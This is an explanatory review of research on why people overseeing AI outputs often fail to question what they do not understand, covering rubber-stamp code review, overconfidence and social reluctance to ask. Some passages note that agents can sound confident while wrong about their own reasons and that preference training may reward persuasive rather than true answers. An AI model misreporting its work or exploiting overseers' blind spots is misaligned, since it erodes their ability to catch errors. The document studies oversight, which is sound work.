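# Why human overseers do or do not question AI outputs they do not understand

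## What it means to question an AI output

People who oversee AI systems spend much of their time judging outputs such as answers, reports, code, plans and requests to carry out an action. Often they cannot fully follow them. Someone comparing two answers about tax law may know no tax law, and a programmer may have to approve a change in a language she began learning last month. Companies and regulators rely on these judgements as a safeguard, so it matters whether overseers make the gap in their understanding known, by asking or by declining to decide, or let the output pass.

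### Three kinds of overseer

An overseer is anyone whose judgement of an AI output should count, including raters, reviewers and supervisors. Their judgements have different uses.

A rater scores or compares model answers for pay. She might see two chatbot replies to a question about mixing two medicines and click on the one she thinks is better. Developers use many such clicks to train a second model to predict which answers raters prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. They also use ratings to compare versions of a model. No patient reads an answer because of one click, but if many raters guess in favour of whatever sounds confident, the training favours confident answers whether or not they are true.

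A reviewer examines AI work and decides whether to approve it before anyone uses it, as when a developer reads an AI-written code change before it joins the shared codebase. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, describes this arrangement as most organisations' first response to AI coding tools. It calls the arrangement a dead end because people approve code when it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too much effort. The paper proposes that a second, independent agent (an AI system that plans and acts with software tools) review the work instead. People would step in only when software flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold, so their own failure to understand a change would no longer prompt a review.

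Not all overseers rubber-stamp AI outputs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some skim code, but one reads and approves every line that goes into serious systems, because colleagues make decisions that depend on that developer knowing exactly how it works.

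A supervisor directs or approves the work of an AI system, or of the people who use one. For example, a coding agent might stop before running a command that would delete old customer records and show a button marked "approve". Clicking it authorises an action that may be impossible to undo. One person can hold several of these roles in an afternoon. The developers in the interviews set limits on their agents, planned the work with them, occasionally watched them run and reviewed the code afterwards.

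### Five ways to question

Questioning means any act that makes non-understanding known and seeks to resolve it. It takes five forms:

- asking the model, as one of the interviewed developers does on meeting a piece of code with no obvious purpose: "Is it actually needed? Should we remove it?"
- asking a person, such as a colleague who knows the software library in question
- abstaining, which means declining to judge an output, by skipping it or marking it "unsure" (a rule for people rating Google's Gemini took the option of skipping away for specialist prompts)
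- holding approval, so that the change stays out of the codebase or the command does not run until someone has explained it
- reporting the doubt, for example to a safety team

Escalation means passing an output or a doubt to someone with more knowledge or authority. Several of the five forms can be escalation, such as a question to an expert or a report to a manager.

Silently rereading the output and rerunning the tests both fall outside the definition. They may be excellent checks, but they don't let anyone else know that the overseer did not understand the output. A bare request that the agent check its own work is a doubtful case. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to add features to an application none of them had seen before. They sorted requests for a check by whether the developer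 gave a reason, such as a symptom or a suspicion. One participant asked the agent to verify something in 29.5% of prompts and to inspect or explain something in 24.6%. That participant's code passed 112 of 136 tests. Asked afterwards to explain the work on the first two tasks, the same person scored 0 out of 14 and said: "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." This is a single case, but it shows that someone can send an agent many requests that look like questions and still understand nothing.

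### Questioning is not the same as finding an error

Most research on oversight concerns errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) defines effective oversight as the ability to detect inadequate outputs and malfunctions and to intervene appropriately, which may include handing the intervention to someone else. The failure researchers usually measure is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output. Older work on machines calls this automation bias.

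Questioning an AI output concerns what the overseer knows, and the output itself may be good. Suppose a reviewer cannot see why a payroll script rounds the same figure twice. She asks, learns that a tax rule requires it, and approves the script. She has found no error, but asking was useful because she can now vouch for the script. A second reviewer reads every line, tries three test cases and approves a script that fails on a fourth. He checked carefully but still relied on a wrong output, and he asked nothing because he believed he understood it. A third approves a script without reading it, and it happens to be correct. A study that counts only errors caught would treat the first and third reviewers alike.

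### The path from confusion to action

For a question to change what happens to an output, five things have to go right in order:

1. The overseer notices that they have not understood.
2. They decide to ask.
3. They have someone or something to ask.
4. They get an answer.
5. They act on it.

A break at any step usually has the same visible result, an approved output, so the causes are hard to tell apart from outside. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues include examples of several breaks. One developer knows when a library is unfamiliar but stops at the second step, saying, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that all looked legitimate. Readers cannot tell from the interview whether that developer had missed anything, and perhaps the developer could not have known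 either.

The third step depends on how an organisation arranges the work. A developer whose agent came from another team did not know which model it ran on, and presumed that the other team had chosen it. Faas and colleagues held workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. One of the four needs identified there was exchange with other overseers and with the AI. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 graded answers, or under 15 seconds each if they looked at all of them, and at that pace even someone willing to question the grades will ask about very few.

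An agent's answers about its output can also be wrong. One of the interviewed developers estimated that an agent is wrong about its own reasons in 10% of cases, and added that it sounds confident throughout. This figure is the developer's impression from 2025, not a measurement. When an agent revises its code in response to an objection, the developer may also feel obliged to review all of it again, because the agent may have changed other parts.

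Abstention shortens the path for the person who abstains. The remaining steps pass to someone else, if anyone picks them up.

### Knowledge and power

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) gives the fullest conceptual account of what an overseer needs. It takes the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a person oversees effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

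One is epistemic access, which they define as sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation. The overseer has to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what each would do. The overseer can be ignorant of a good deal and still know enough for the task.

Another is causal power, the power to intervene. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that a person can disregard the ranking. A "pseudo-option", which only seems to give influence, does not count. Examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default.

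The other two conditions are self-control, which exhaustion or a very dull job can undermine, and fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. On this account, epistemic access, causal power and self-control together make a person morally responsible. So an organisation that puts someone in charge of outputs they cannot understand, or cannot stop, has not made that person morally responsible for the result.

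In this scheme, questioning is a way for overseers to gain epistemic access they lack. It also requires some power, though less than a stop button gives. The overseer must be able to delay, or at least to have "I don't know" recorded as an answer. A rater whose form offers only "A is better" and "B is better" influences the model's training but cannot signal that a given click was a guess.

The two conditions may also affect each other. In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. These are reports of feelings, so they do not establish that powerless overseers know less. But people who feel that way may well see less point in asking.

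Sterz and colleagues offer a framework but no data, and they say that linking particular working conditions to particular effects will take considerable empirical research. Some of their suggestions could either help or hinder oversight. A duty to justify decisions might make an overseer more attentive, but it might also lead the same overseer to leave a doubtful output alone if overriding it means filing a report. They also compare their framework with the European Union's AI Act. Article 14(4) of the Act lists what overseers of high-risk systems should be able to do, including interpreting the output, disregarding it and halting the system. None of the five items on the list mentions asking anyone a question, although a separate article calls for training, authority and support.

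### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to show how much questioning could matter. Suppose a reviewer receives N outputs, of which a share e contain an error. She understands a share u of the outputs, and catches a share d of the errors in those. Of the outputs she does not understand, she questions a share q, and when the output is wrong a question exposes the error with probability r. Then:

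Errors that pass = N · e · [u(1 − d) + (1 − u)(1 − q·r)]

The first term in the brackets covers errors she misses in work she understands. The second covers errors in work she does not understand, which she misses unless she asks a question and it succeeds. She asks N(1 − u)q questions.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 10% of which are wrong, and a reviewer understands 70% of the outputs and catches 80% of the errors in those. Of the 100 errors, 70 are in outputs she understands, and she misses 14 of them. The other 30 are in outputs she does not understand. If she questions a tenth of these outputs and catches the error whenever she questions a wrong one, she catches 3 errors and misses 27, which brings the total missed to 41.

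| Share questioned (q) | Chance a question exposes the error (r) | Errors that pass | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 41 | 30 |
| 80% | 1 | 20 | 240 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 32 | 240 |

Questioning AI outputs far more often halves the errors if the answers are good. When only half the questions expose the error, more than half of that reduction disappears.

At five minutes each, the 210 extra questions take 17.5 hours. If r is 1, they stop 21 errors, or one every 50 minutes. Spending that long is well worthwhile for a payroll error but absurd for a typing mistake. Of the 240 questions, 216 concern correct outputs, so a conscientious reviewer will hear nine times out of ten that everything was fine, which does not encourage people to keep asking.

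If the share of outputs she understands falls from 70% to 30%, with everything else unchanged and r at 1, 69 errors pass when she questions 10% of the outputs she does not understand, and 20 pass when she questions 80% of them. Questioning outputs is therefore most useful to people whose AI tools produce work beyond their own expertise.

The formula is crude because it treats understanding as all or nothing, leaves out the chance that a muddled answer leads someone to reject good work, and assumes that errors are equally common in outputs the reviewer can and cannot follow. If errors are more common in the outputs she cannot follow, as they may well be, questioning is worth more than the table shows. Each of the two probabilities also combines several steps of the path. If a reviewer notices half of her failures to understand, decides to ask in half of those cases, and has someone to ask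 in 40% of the cases where she decides to, q is 10%. In the same way, r depends on getting a sound answer and acting on it.

### How little anyone has measured

Few studies measure q directly. A researcher would have to identify which outputs a person did not understand, then count how many of those the person questioned. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe existing research on oversight as mostly conceptual, or limited to controlled and rather artificial checking tasks with proxy measures.

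The nearest figure comes from *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students built a small web game. Half used an agent that edited the code directly, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Of the 27 students with the agent, 6 ever asked it for an explanation, and such requests made up about 4.6% of all their prompts. The students with the agent later did substantially worse than the chatbot group on questions about their own code, so they had plenty to ask about.

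The 4.6% is a share of all prompts, whether or not the student had failed to understand something, so it does not estimate q. The students also worked for course credit under a time limit, and nobody had told them that a comprehension test would follow, so they had less reason to ask than a reviewer who must answer for the code. Other studies combine questioning with other behavior. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts questions to a coding agent together with test runs and code reading. Much of the evidence about q is therefore indirect. It comes from errors that people missed, from interviews about work they let through, and from workplaces where the thing nobody understood did not involve AI.

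## How people miss that they have not understood

An overseer who wrongly believes she has understood an output sees no reason to ask about it, even if her employer gives her spare time and patient colleagues. Psychologists were studying this mistake long before chatbots existed, using everyday objects such as zips and can openers. Research on people who read AI output is recent, and much of it concerns code.

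### The illusion of explanatory depth

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one can explain how something works in more detail than one really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how Rozenblit and Keil measured it. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things work, including a zip and a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

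People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to explain. The first experiment had only 16 participants, all students at Yale, but other researchers have since found the effect in experts, novices and children, and for the consequences of government policies as well as for devices. In a later calculation from two of the original studies, the effect was about half a standard deviation, which is moderate.

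People overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, draw the same contrast. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia notices at once, but an explanation has layers, and knowing the top one can feel like knowing them all. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people replace a hard question with an easier one, and that the English language contributes to this. In English, "How does this work?" can also be a question about how to use something. A person who asks it while holding a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to pair the speaker with a phone, and has no interest in radio waves.

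A reviewer who knows what a program is for and has watched it run could likewise mistake this for knowing how the code works. This is an extrapolation, because Rozenblit and Keil did not study people who approve work done by other people or by machines. But code has many of the layered causes that produce the illusion of explanatory depth.

Trying to explain reduced the illusion, but the wording of the request seems to matter. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found that asking people how a political policy would work made their opinions more moderate, while asking for their reasons for supporting it did not. People can list reasons without noticing what they don't understand. If this carries over to reviewing AI outputs, the question "Why are you approving this?" on a review form will expose fewer gaps in understanding than "How does it work?" Comprehension audits, which would require the people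 responsible for AI-written work to explain it to an auditor, rely on the same idea.

Expertise does not fully protect people from overestimating what they understand. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, though not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. In other research, people overestimated their knowledge more when an experimenter told them that a topic fell within their expertise. A job title such as "senior reviewer" might have a similar effect.

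There is only weak evidence that tired or hurried people overrate their understanding more. Gaviria and Corredor had 255 students rate their understanding of events in their country's history, some of them under time pressure while holding dot patterns and syllables in memory. The extra load had no direct effect on how much students overrated their understanding. The only sign of a link came from an exploratory analysis, in which load went with worse memory performance, and worse memory performance went with more overrating. The experiment also failed to reproduce Gaviria and Corredor's earlier finding that people overrate their understanding more on topics they feel they ought to know.

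### Ease as a sign of understanding

People rarely test their understanding before they judge it. They rely on cues, one of which is fluency, the feeling that something is easy to process. Fluency is a reasonable cue. In the memory research that Gaviria and Corredor summarise, people tend to study material that feels hard for longer, predict that they will remember less of it, and actually remember less. But fluency can mislead when the ease comes from something other than the reader's knowledge. For example, a tidy summary of a contract reads smoothly whether or not the reader could tell that it leaves out an exception.

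*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an essay on people who take personal problems to chatbots, argues that language models are well suited to producing this false ease. They can turn a muddle into an orderly story, link reasons neatly to consequences, and choose examples close to the user's life. The user then feels the matter is clear and is less likely to check it elsewhere. This is plausible, but the essay has no measurements of its own. Training on raters' preferences could make the problem worse if it teaches models to write whatever convinces people.

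Easy access to information can also create false confidence. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe that they "know" whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. An overseer who knows she could ask the model at any moment might therefore not feel that she needs to.

However, AI output is not always easy to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) notes widespread anecdotal complaints that such text is hard to follow, and says that academics have paid little attention to the problem. When readers find a text hard, its fluency cannot explain why they miss that they have not understood it.

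### How well people judge their understanding of AI output

Several studies measure how well people understand AI output, and some compare this with how well people think they understand it. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues (2021) in which an AI system explained its decisions to users. The users felt they understood how it behaved, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. Rozenblit and Keil found the same pattern, but their participants were already overconfident before the study, whereas the users in Chromik's experiment felt they had just learned something.

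*Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, reports a 2025 study by Etkin and colleagues in which people with strong comprehension skills understood AI summaries less accurately than the original text. The suggested reason is that the summaries left out critical details. A summary doesn't show where details were removed, so even a careful reader may not notice that they are missing.

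Reading a model's reasoning text, the step-by-step working that many models write before an answer, may not correct a misunderstanding. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which steps in such a text had influenced a later step, and checked their answers against counterfactual measurements on the model. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where they largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that participants were confident, and a reader can judge an answer correctly without knowing which step produced it. But the result suggests that a reviewer who checks her reading of the steps with a colleague may find that he has made the same mistake.

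*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for code. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java unaided and another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third task. They did not know that a comprehension test would follow. After participants rated their understanding, the researchers planted errors in the code for all three tasks and asked participants to find them.

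| Code | Planted errors found | Time per error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People understood the chatbot's code less well than their own, though much better than a stranger's. Their ratings only partly reflected this. Of the 33 who gave usable ratings, 12 rated their own code higher, 3 rated the chatbot's higher and 18 gave both the same score. These figures may overstate how many people missed the difference, because the scale had only five points and 24 of the 33 gave their own code the top mark, which left little room to show a modest gap. Ratings did track performance, with each extra point associated with about 20% less time per planted error. In interviews after the test, every participant agreed that they generally understand generated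 code less well than code they write.

These people had a rough sense of how much they understood, but many would have needed a more precise one to notice the gap. Even when they noticed it, they did not check more. The chatbot saved them about ten minutes on a task that took nearly 25 minutes by hand, yet the researchers saw no obvious difference in how they verified the two pieces of code. Only two of the 35 prompted the chatbot again to check its code.

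### A coding agent with hidden defects

Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it carefully. The interviewees said they checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake, and once a tool had been right for a while. One would look at a few functions an agent had written and carry on without reading the rest. Another pointed out that a long exchange with an agent can be mindless too, if it consists of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever just broke.

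People differed in whether they knew at the time that they were not paying attention. One was well aware of it and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another said of busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." A third started paying attention only when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

For the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills worked with a coding agent on six short functions for tasks such as reconciling members' bills. The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In each of two rounds, participants received one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed, in an order that varied from person to person. Participants could submit only code that passed a set of automatic checks. Solutions with silent defects passed, while visible failures did not and came with a comment that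 pointed out the problem. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

In the billing task, the defective code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to ask herself how the code handled refunds.

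One task had no usable outcome, which left 71 with silent defects. The researchers traced how far each participant got:

| Stage reached | Tasks | What stopped others from going further |
|---|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 | 6 relied on the required checks alone |
| Did some extra checking | 65 | 23 checked only in a general way |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 examined a different risk |
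| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 did not see what it meant |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 failed to fix it |
| Fixed it | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects in another way, at least one of them by reading the code and editing it directly. This brought the total fixed to 28 of 71, or 39%.

People did extra checking in more than nine tasks out of ten, so laziness explains little of this. About two-thirds of the 43 failures came from people who never examined a risk specific to the task. Some reran an example, and some asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. The person had recognised the defect in only 4 of the 43 failures. Five people produced evidence that revealed the defect but misread it, and saw no problem even with the wrong answer on the screen.

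Some of this checking consisted of questions to the agent. The researchers sorted 216 messages by purpose, including requests for an explanation, but the paper does not report how many messages had each purpose, so it does not show how often people asked the agent to explain code they had not understood.

A manager who asked these participants whether they were sure would have learned almost nothing about whether they had succeeded. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not.

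Asking "How thoroughly did you check?" would have worked a little better. Participants' average answer was 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Among the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the rating was 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks, since people who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not generally check more. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they caught it. They may have been reading and thinking, but the logs are not enough to confirm this.

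More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%, though the beginners' figure represents only two of 12 defects. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so the people with the most to ask about felt no greater need to ask.

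Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were about as likely to do extra checking in both rounds (92% and 91%), but in the second they targeted it better and recognised far more of the defects. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks and, after failing one, began to suspect traps in the questions. The improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice, and the study had no group without feedback for comparison. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, and participants did not get better at knowing when they had missed a defect.

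Participants may have been more alert right after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that difference is real, a single success is enough to make people less alert again. But the second group consisted of six people, the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, and the result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .046). Across all orders, participants caught roughly two in five silent defects whether the visible failure in that round came earlier or later. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, and I would not design a review process around it.

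The overall success rate should not be generalized far either. It ranged from 8% on a task about overlapping class times to 75% on the billing task, so a different set of planted defects would have given a different average. The tasks were also much smaller than most professional code. The sequence of stages is likely to generalize better than any of the percentages.

### Unaware, or aware and accepting anyway

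Not all of the confident misses show people who thought they had understood the code. Participants were asked how confident they were that the solution met the requirements, and someone can be sure of that because the tests passed while knowing that they do not understand the code. One participant, who accepted the code and ran the tests, said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation". Another accepted code because writing it independently would have taken too long.

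Other studies describe similar people. Ten of Oertel and colleagues' interviewees said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one summed it up as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." The Copilot user who could explain none of the finished work recognised this afterwards.

Some people notice that they have not understood an output but still do not ask about it. An exercise that exposes gaps in understanding would show them only what they already know. Other people do not see the gap, so giving them more time or a better reason to ask would not help. People in both groups may say they are confident, so a confidence rating cannot separate them.

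No one has counted how the 43 failures divide between them. Researchers could easily do so by asking participants for separate ratings, one for "Does this work?" and one for "Could you explain how?", and then having them explain the code. Someone who gives a high second rating but a poor explanation has not noticed that they don't understand the code, while someone who gives a low second rating and still approves the code has noticed. Oertel and colleagues did the part about understanding, but their participants did not decide whether to approve the code, because the experimenters' own tests determined whether a solution was good enough.

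### When readers credit the author for their confusion

A reader can also notice that a text is difficult and draw the wrong conclusion. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argued that obscure writing usually counts against its author, but readers of an admired thinker may judge a passage profound because they have failed to grasp it. They trust the author and expect the passage to be worth the effort. When they can't find a satisfying meaning, they think it more likely that the thought is deep, or that they aren't clever enough, than that the author has written nonsense. Sperber also argued that the effect can grow in a group, because each admirer's respect gives the others another reason to keep trusting the author, even though few of them have understood the text.

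Some readers treat their confusion as evidence that an output is good, when it ought to prompt a question. This discourages questions more than failing to notice the confusion would. The inference is sometimes reasonable, since most people could not follow a correct proof in advanced mathematics and would be right to blame their own training. But these readers have no way to tell whether an output is beyond their training or flawed, and they stop looking for one.

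In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), the mathematician Kimmo Eriksson showed the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, to 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. He had inserted a sentence from an unrelated paper into one of the abstracts. The sentence contained an equation that made no sense there. Participants tended to judge the research with the equation to be of higher quality, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

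The experiment shows that something readers cannot interpret may raise their opinion of a text, but it doesn't show why. Some may have puzzled over the equation and deferred to it, as Sperber's account suggests, while others may have glanced at it and taken mathematics as a sign of serious work. The readers also didn't have to act on the research or answer for it.

Some of these conditions are also present when people use AI. Many people use models that have a reputation for passing hard exams, and they often receive dense technical answers containing an unexplained formula. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that belief in a source's authority can lead people to mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Raters and reviewers without the relevant training would be in the same position as Eriksson's humanities graduates.

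A chatbot user can quickly ask what a sentence means, which a reader of a famous philosopher usually can't do. Most users have also heard that chatbots make things up, so when they are confused they can suspect the output instead of themselves. The little evidence there is points away from self-blame, at least for code. Eight participants in Oertel and colleagues' study, mostly novices, blamed the generated code when they tried to explain why they had understood it less well. They said that it was not what they or another person would have written, that it used unfamiliar functions or that it was too complicated. But the exercises were short, a test had just made the participants think about their comprehension, and the chatbot was a modest one with no great reputation to defer to.

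I know of no experiment that has tested the guru effect on AI text directly. Researchers could easily adapt Eriksson's design to do so. They would put a meaningless formula into some of the reports that reviewers have to approve, attribute each report at random to a person, an unknown model or a famous model, and record which reviewers ask what the formula means.

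## Social reasons for not asking

A reviewer who knows she hasn't understood an AI-written report must decide whether to let others find out. Asking a colleague or sending the report back with a note that she couldn't follow it would reveal a gap in her knowledge. Her choice depends partly on what she thinks her colleagues have understood and partly on what she expects them to think of her. Most of the research on this comes from classrooms, student life and ordinary workplaces. The experiments that involve AI mainly measure whether people follow its advice or how others judge them for using it, rather than whether people ask questions about its output.

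### Everyone is confused and nobody asks

*When Social Comparison Goes Awry* (Miller and McFarland, 1991) describes a common situation in which a professor pauses during a complex lecture to invite questions. The students hide their confusion and glance at one another. Nobody raises a hand, and each student concludes that the others have understood and that he is the only one who is lost.

This is an example of pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately share a doubt and each believes the others do not. Why a confused student misreads his classmates is harder to explain than why he keeps quiet, since he knows that he is only pretending to be calm himself.

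*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a research review by Dale Miller, describes an experiment that he and Cathy McFarland published in 1987. An assignment confused the participants, but they did not ask the experimenter to clarify it. Those who admitted that fear of embarrassment had stopped them thought the other participants had not asked because the assignment had not confused them. People can therefore explain their own behaviour differently from the same behaviour in others. The result does not show what share of confused people ask, and the participants had much less at stake than someone approving a payroll system.

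Miller and McFarland argue that people feel their own embarrassment directly but have to guess at anyone else's, so they come to believe they are more bashful and self-conscious than average, and to assume that a fear strong enough to silence them would not silence others. People also overestimate how much their feelings show, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency. A reviewer in a meeting may think she looks lost while her colleagues look composed, without realising that she looks as composed as they do.

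Nobody in these studies was judging AI outputs. If the pattern carries over, it should depend on what overseers can see of one another. When three developers review a code change in turn, the third sees two approvals and no questions. Raters who work alone at home can't misread silence they don't see, but they could still get a false picture from the most visible people. Miller's review describes how large groups misjudge their own opinions because their most vocal members are unrepresentative. Similarly, the people who post most about an AI tool on a company forum may be those who find its output easiest to follow.

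### Is it reasonable to read silence as understanding?

Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen (2014) argue that people in a state of pluralistic ignorance are often rational. Grosz (2020), who disagrees, sets out their argument in *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance*. A person in this state can see how everyone else behaves, but he also knows from his own case that behaviour can hide what someone thinks. Bjerring and colleagues hold that the evidence from the group's behaviour usually outweighs the evidence from his own case. Their main example is a new student at a party where everyone drinks heavily. He doesn't enjoy it, but he has seen nothing to suggest that the others feel the same way.

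Grosz objects that some evidence can cancel the support that other evidence gave, rather than just add weight to one side. Suppose a table looks red to a shopper, and a sales clerk then tells her that a red light is shining on it. The clerk has not said that the table is some other colour, but its appearance no longer gives the shopper a reason to think it is red.

In the same way, an adviser to a cruel dictator might praise a policy she thinks unsound and hear the rest of the cabinet praise it too. Anyone who disagreed would have an excellent reason to pretend, so she can't learn from the praise what the others believe. The classroom case is less clear, because embarrassment is a much smaller threat and some confused students might well speak up. Here Grosz argues only that the student should suspend judgement, because he can't rule out that the others are hiding their confusion. Similarly,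 a shopper who reads a notice that the shop sometimes uses coloured lights can't trust the colour a table appears to be.

Miller and McFarland's research suggests a defence of the student, who could take his classmates' silence at face value if he really were more easily embarrassed than they are. Grosz answers that the student can tell by introspection that he is easily embarrassed, but not whether he is more so than his classmates. However, Grosz accepts that outside information can make it rational for him to believe that they understand, as when a lecturer who seems sincere falsely says that every previous class found the material easy. A manager who announces that an AI tool's reports are easy to follow might have the same effect on reviewers.

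Much of this dispute comes down to how often confused people ask. Suppose a reviewer thinks that each colleague has a probability p of having understood a report, that those who understood have no questions, and that a confused colleague asks with probability a. If a colleague stays silent, the probability that he understood is:

p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

With five colleagues, each with an even chance of having understood, silence all round means very different things depending on a:

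| Chance that a confused colleague asks | Chance that one silent colleague understood | Chance that all five understood |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 4% |
| 50% | 67% | 13% |
| 90% | 91% | 62% |

If confused people nearly always ask, the reviewer can reasonably conclude that she is probably the only one who is lost. If they seldom ask, she learns almost nothing from the silence, since the chance that all five understood was 3% before anyone could speak. These figures assume that one colleague's understanding is independent of another's, which would not be true if the report were gibberish. Her own silence is some evidence that confused people do not always ask, and it is the only case she can observe directly.

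Grosz concedes that a student who decides that the others may be confused too might still hide his own confusion. Some evidence from student life suggests that correcting people's beliefs about their peers changes what they do. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) had some new students discuss, as a group, how they might be overestimating their peers' comfort with drinking. These students later reported drinking less than others whose discussion had been about individual decisions.

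But conversations may be harder to change. Miller's review describes a study by Chernoff and Davison (2005), who corrected students' beliefs about how much sexual risk their peers took. Over the next six months, women reported fewer partners and men reported using condoms more. Neither group reported any change in how often they talked to partners about safe sex, although participants had set themselves that goal too. Similarly, reviewers who are told that their colleagues are also confused may still be reluctant to start an awkward conversation, a problem that training in speaking up tries to address.

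### What a question costs the person who asks

A reviewer who suspects that no one understands an AI output may still prefer that somebody else say so. The economists Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang (2019) distinguished two reasons people avoid seeking information. One is signalling, the worry that asking will make the other person think them less able. The other is shame, which people can feel even when the other person already knows how able they are. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, reports their conclusion that signalling matters more.

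If people avoid asking questions mainly because asking can make them look ignorant, they should be most reluctant when others expect them to know the answer. A tax lawyer would then find it easier to ask about the statistics in an AI-written report than about its account of tax law. This is unfortunate, because her colleagues rely on her for the tax law.

In *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* (2015), Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer found that people hesitate to ask for advice because they expect to look incompetent, but that others tend to see those who ask as more competent than those who don't. Askers made a better impression when the task was difficult rather than easy, when they asked the person judging them rather than somebody else, and when they asked an expert.

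The two sets of findings are compatible, because people can act on a fear that is exaggerated. They also suggest that a question about an AI output is safest when it is difficult and put privately to an expert. A database specialist will probably think more highly of a developer who asks about a difficult query this way, but a developer who asks about something elementary in front of the whole team cannot count on that. Asking for advice also flatters the listener more than admitting that one did not understand the output. Neither study used AI outputs, so we can only infer how far either result applies to them.

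Higher status could make asking harder or easier. Colleagues expect a new employee to ask questions, while a senior reviewer has a reputation to protect. But a long record of good work should make a single question weaker evidence of incompetence. A junior employee might fear retaliation from a manager as well as embarrassment. People have less reason to fear either in teams with psychological safety, the shared belief that one can ask or object without being punished or humiliated.

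Asking the model in private removes the audience and most of these social risks. Yet in Balepur and colleagues' study, most of the students who had a coding agent never asked it for an explanation, so embarrassment in front of others is unlikely to be the only reason people don't ask.

### When others can see how much someone relies on AI

Concern about their image can also make people turn down good advice. The economist David Almog tested this in two experiments that used the same task. Participants sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. For each image, they chose an answer and then saw a recommendation from an AI system that they knew was right 85% of the time. If the recommendation differed from their answer, they could keep their own or switch.

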